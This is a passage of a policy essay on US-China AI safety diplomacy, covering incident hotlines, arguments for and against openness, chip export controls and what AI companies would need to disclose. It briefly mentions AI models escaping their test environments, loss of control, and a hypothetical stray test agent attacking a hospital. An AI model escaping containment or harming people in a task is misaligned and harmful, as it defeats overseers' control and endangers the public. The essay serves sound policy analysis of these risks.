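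At the same event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed technical exchanges on how to test for loss of control and how to build test environments that a model can't escape. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought arms control was the wrong framework for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. He preferred standards and guidelines. An incident channel fits his advice fairly well because it wouldn't limit either side's models and would gradually produce some of the missing data.

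Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, made a similar request in December. Wickham reports in *UK MI6 chief urges crisis hotlines to address 'unprecedented' AI danger* that she said the West and China could agree on "crisis hotlines and incident reporting" without agreeing on everything. Her proposal would bring in Britain, whose institute has more money for testing than its American counterpart. But a wider network would need staff in more countries, and more governments could leak a report.

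Routine use would have helped less in 2023, when China declined a call it could easily have taken. Beijing had suspended regular military talks the previous August because of a dispute over Taiwan, so a government can deliberately end even routine contact. The best protection is probably to have low-level staff handle ordinary messages. A minister who takes an American call during a dispute may seem to be making a political concession, but a technician concedes nothing by confirming that a stray American test agent attacked a Chinese hospital. The two governments could agree in writing to continue these technical messages even when they have suspended all other contact, and test that promise by sending one during their next tariff dispute.

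## Why would either government agree to be more open?

A government that warns a rival about accidents at its own companies risks embarrassment and gives away information, and it cannot be sure the rival will do the same. Washington and Beijing have agreed in principle to take that risk, but each has been careful about how it explains this in public.

Trump often sounds opposed to such openness. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could stifle the technology, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he also spoke of harmful elements that need careful management. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted the contrast between the talks and his public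 position. The two are compatible, since telling China how American companies test their models would not limit what those companies build.

Bessent gave a fuller reason on 10 November, saying the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". This is close to what Kissinger and his co-authors wanted in 2021. Bessent also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, and in September he had ruled out a pause in AI development "because the Chinese won't pause".

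In July Xi called for AI to stay "always under human control" and opposed "overstretching the national security concept", according to Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026). The second remark was probably aimed at restrictions such as the American chip controls. In September foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the dialogue rested on respect, fairness and reciprocity, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Beijing is not known to have offered to slow down either, and DonanımHaber reported that Chinese experts opposed the slowdown that OpenAI and Anthropic had called for.

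### The American case for saying little

McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* makes the fullest American case for caution. McGuire ran policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council and had earlier worked on arms control with Russia. He thinks Beijing worries more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models, so it treats safety talks as a way to get technology. He points to Geneva, where American technical experts described the greatest shared risks and Chinese diplomats complained about export controls.

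McGuire expects Beijing to see any limit on its AI as arms control. Leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and they think concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Chinese leaders have also never been through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which frightened American and Soviet leaders into their first agreements.

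If the United States is ahead, it may also reveal more than it learns. An American engineer who explains how a test exposed a dangerous ability could save a Chinese laboratory months of work, while a laboratory that is behind usually has less to teach in return.

American officials also fear a familiar tactic, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), in which Beijing says it is behind, asks for allowances, and gets a deal that Washington later regrets. The article's examples are China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama administration's talks on cybersecurity. Even CNAS (2026), Paul Scharre's think tank, which favours diplomacy, admits that Beijing has a poor record of keeping the 2015 cybersecurity deal. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* adds that nobody could tell a research programme that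 complied with a treaty from one that cheated, because AI has no countable measure like naval tonnage.

Most of these are arguments against a treaty. R Street recommends talking without signing anything, and McGuire would accept a dialogue limited to safety, though he thinks the September result may be close to the most the relationship allows. China could gain by stalling only if the United States held something back while waiting. The United States did not do so in November, when it tightened its chip rules days before the summit.

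Both sides can use talks to gather intelligence. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) see this as an advantage because Washington would learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. American researchers can already download many Chinese models, but a meeting is one of the few places where they could ask why a Chinese developer thought a model was safe to release.

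McGuire proposes closing the gaps in the export controls and widening the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He expects China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would keep its own promises for fear of being caught. But the United States would lose interest in limits as its lead grew, because it would have more to give up. The nuclear record is mixed. Moscow accepted the hotline while it was far behind, but it accepted limits on its arsenal only when it was near parity.

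The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) argues instead that when two powers are nearly equal, it is too dangerous for either to let the other turn frontier models into weapons without some understanding of where the red lines are.

### The Chinese case for saying little

Before the September talks, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, thinks Chinese officials clearly share this fear after watching Washington cite national security to justify blacklists and export controls. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

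Openness can also hurt the side that is behind. If Chinese officials said which tests their laboratories lacked the computing power to run, Washington would learn which of its restrictions were working. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, writes in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that nuclear weapons and other key strategic capabilities are too sensitive for mutual transparency in the near term. He would start with less sensitive subjects, such as the unreliability of large models and their possible use by terrorists.

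The timing of American chip rules has strengthened the suspicion. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Treasury and the State Department helped draft the rules that preceded the Shenzhen summit. Bessent, who leads the AI talks for Washington, therefore also runs a department that helps decide which chips China can get. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures that week.

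The new rules are weak evidence of bad faith, because Washington had never publicly offered to relax its controls in return for talks. According to the same article, officials in Beijing blame the rules on divisions within the Trump administration. If they are right, a coordinated deception is less likely. But the episode shows that joining the dialogue will not protect China from further restrictions.

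Asia Times (2026) reports that other Chinese commentators argue almost the reverse, claiming that Washington asked for talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. If that were true, China would have less reason to fear exposing its weakness. American sceptics face a similar problem when they cite their country's lead as a reason for silence but also warn that China could soon catch up.

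*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) answers the Chinese sceptics by arguing that an AI system that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule. The think tank suspects that Beijing trusts its control over Chinese laboratories and expects the greatest danger to come from an American company that rushes out a model under pressure from investors. If so, China needs to know how Washington supervises those companies. This is a guess about what Chinese leaders believe, but the Hugging Face break-in gave them reason to believe it.

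### Openness without trust

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its AI safer for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and talks would let each see roughly how the other was doing it. Without any information, leaders would assume that their rival was sacrificing safety to win the race. The talks would not need to produce a binding agreement, and neither side would have to believe the other's promises.

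He thinks officials can learn something even from people they distrust. If a Chinese delegation says it takes a risk "very seriously", the Americans cannot rely on that, but they can ask which tests the Chinese tried, which ones failed and what the laboratory changed afterwards. Detailed answers to such questions are hard to fake for people who have not done the work.

The talks show whether a rival understands a danger, but not whether it will act on that understanding. Soviet biologists understood the dangers of germ weapons very well and still built them in secret. Sheehan accepts this limit and would combine what the talks reveal with an analysis of the rival's interests.

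In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) argues that intense competition is the reason for diplomacy. His best evidence is the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, which took more than a year to negotiate even though hardly anyone would argue against it. Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so China had to differ publicly with Russia to agree to it. The governments probably attach some meaning to a sentence they bargained over so hard.

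Chinese supporters of talks make similar arguments. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls for practical cooperation alongside competition. In the CISS collection, she warns that as AI systems become more opaque, governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. Xue Lan heads Tsinghua's institute for the international governance of AI. In a July interview with the People's Daily, he discussed AI's risks and China's responsibility for governing it, according to Pekingnology. The Communist Party owns the newspaper, so the interview suggests the subject is politically acceptable, though not that the government has adopted his views.

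The idea also has support outside the circle of Track II participants. Even McGuire thinks dialogue could build some confidence.

### Is the American lead worth protecting with secrecy?

McGuire estimates that China is eight months behind and will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power this year as American firms will have. If both figures are right, a fiftyfold advantage in one of the main inputs has given the United States a lead of less than a year. McGuire attributes the small gap to the American chips that Chinese companies still buy, smuggle or rent abroad, and he predicts a much longer lead once Washington stops them. Sheehan puts more weight on the inventiveness of Chinese researchers, who have done well with far less computing power.

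The figures fit both explanations, but the new chip rules offer a partial test. If the rules work as intended and, a year or two later, the gap is still about eight months, McGuire's prediction will look doubtful. The United States also has a financial advantage. In May, Sheehan told the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI was worth nearly $800 billion, while leading publicly traded Chinese AI companies were worth about $20 billion. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, said some heads of Chinese laboratories doubted they would ever catch up.

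Even a large lead justifies secrecy only about things that secrecy can protect. In April the White House's science office accused Chinese actors, though not the Chinese government, of "distilling" American models on an industrial scale. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a better one. Anyone with enough access to a company's product can attempt it, so American officials would not prevent it by saying less in meetings with Chinese officials.

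The main consideration in the talks is how much a particular disclosure would help a rival. Sheehan gives the example of a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, and thinks Washington would probably want even its adversaries to use it. If the same technique also let Chinese developers do eight months' work 2 percent faster, they would gain about five days. But nobody can measure these percentages reliably in advance, and a government that fears losing its lead will tend to assume the worst.

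### Are the dangers shared?

McGuire agrees that both countries would suffer if a terrorist group used AI to develop a biological weapon, but he doubts whether Beijing cares enough to act. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Chinese delegation in Geneva dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical. Sullivan attributes this to China's focus on practical applications, while Remler doubts that Chinese officials are as ignorant of the risks as they suggest.

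Some evidence suggests that Chinese concern has grown since then. Concordia AI found that the number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety published each month rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, as Thorbecke reports. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models for seven kinds of extreme risk. But Concordia also found that only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety results with any of their releases over the past year. The number of developers publishing results is probably a better guide to concern than the number of papers, because a company can lose customers if it publishes a bad result.

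The two governments do not share every danger. McGuire thinks Chinese cyberattacks using AI may soon be the largest threat to American security, and a common fear of terrorists would not persuade either government to give up spying on the other. The CCTV account proposed starting talks by distinguishing "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". Center for American Progress staff think any serious discussion would have to begin with that distinction.

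The distinction is hard to draw for published models. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so an American official may see limits on publication as a safety measure. Beijing relies on free models to win users abroad, so a Chinese official may see the same limits as an attack on China's export strategy. Both could be right, but the two governments at least have a common starting point, because an updated Chinese safety framework issued in September 2025 also warns that open models make misuse easier.

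### Can the talks be kept apart from chips?

Singer, Sheehan and McGuire all reject a deal in which Washington relaxes its chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. Sheehan argues that making AI safe takes sustained effort, and that a government that does it only as a concession will do it half-heartedly. On the Chinese side, CISS also wants to manage shared risks separately from competition, and suggests exercises in which both countries work through the same imagined AI failure.

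However, leaving chips off the agenda suits Washington better than Beijing, because the United States keeps its controls and China cannot press the request it cares about most. Sheehan and his colleagues may be right about safety, but a Chinese negotiator could still see their rule as an American bargaining position. McGuire's combination of safety talks and "maximum pressure" is close to what Chinese sceptics describe as bad faith.

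The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the American restrictions disrupted progress towards a global framework for AI safety. This is hard to test because Washington imposed its broad chip controls in October 2022, before the two governments had held any official AI talks, so there are no talks from before the controls to compare with later ones.

Later events give some support to both views. Chips dominated the Geneva talks. Six months later, with the controls still in force, Biden and Xi agreed on their nuclear statement. In November 2026, only days after the new chip rules, China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the Shenzhen summit. The dispute has therefore not prevented general statements or agreements to keep talking, but nobody has yet shown that the two sides could exchange anything as useful as a testing method while it continues.

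### What the companies would have to tell first

Before Bessent could explain to China how Americans test frontier models, he would need the companies to tell him:

- what their unreleased models can do with the safeguards switched off
- which tests they ran, and what the tests missed
- whether a model has escaped its test environment
- who can stop a training run or a release, and on what grounds

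Some of this already reaches Washington. An executive order of 2 June created a "voluntary framework" for American models, but the administration has not published it. The Center for American Progress calls the result a secret licensing system. The government used export controls to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. But unless the US government publishes its rules, it would have trouble explaining them to China, and Chinese officials could not easily check whether American companies followed them.

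China's government has a more formal source of information because its regulations require companies to register and test models. Sheehan thinks Americans could learn from how this system works without copying its censorship.

The CCTV account also demanded that Washington investigate its own companies and submit them to outside audits before asking China to restrict its models. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States has mostly met this demand, citing investigations of OpenAI by state attorneys general and an Illinois law that requires independent audits. That assessment is generous, because the Illinois audits do not begin until January 2028 and one state's law does not commit the federal government.

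Company leaders have been more willing than either government to talk about slowing down. In a letter endorsed by OpenAI and Anthropic, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and OpenAI's chief scientist favours voluntary slowdowns until developers share safety standards. The letter does not specify how pacing would work or what an American company would let a Chinese inspector see.

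Anthropic also wants the United States to keep its lead over China. A Chinese official who reads both positions could conclude that Anthropic wants everyone to slow down with China still behind. The CCTV post that set out conditions for the talks attacked the company by name.

Reuters reported that before the September talks, Washington suggested that American and Chinese laboratories "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks involving AI. Engineers could exchange warnings faster than ministers could, but each company would decide how much its own government learned.

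### What Washington could offer

The Center for American Progress proposed five outcomes for the September talks. By early December, the two governments had partly achieved some of them.

| Proposal | Known result |
|---|---|
| A "red phone" for urgent AI safety concerns | An announced incident channel, not known to be working |
| A shared definition of a "genuine security threat" | None published |
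| A working group on slowing development, with a date for its next meeting | A general dialogue, with no published account of the November round |
| A joint declaration that research on controlling AI should be public | None |
| A statement by both presidents on loss of control | No joint text |

The proposal on research could go ahead without China's agreement. The Center for American Progress wants American companies to publish their best methods for keeping models under human control, and sees benefits even if Chinese companies publish nothing in return. A method that stops a Chinese model from escaping also protects Americans, especially if the developer gives the model away. Washington would not have to trust or inspect anyone, but safety methods that also help attackers would still have to be withheld.

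CNAS recommends an offer on military AI, which Bessent's dialogue is poorly placed to cover. The two presidents would refresh the American principles of 2023, which 54 other countries support, and order their armed forces to work out the details. Sun is more cautious and would have the two sides build on the principles they already share before rushing into substantive military talks.

An easier offer would be a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in, with time for Chinese officials to ask questions. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, thinks honesty about what Americans are seeing could have a large influence on China. OpenAI and outside investigators have already published much of what they know, so the briefing would reveal little. Answering questions would need more care, because a good answer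 might describe how OpenAI monitors its agents. The questions would also help the Americans judge how well the Chinese understand the problem.
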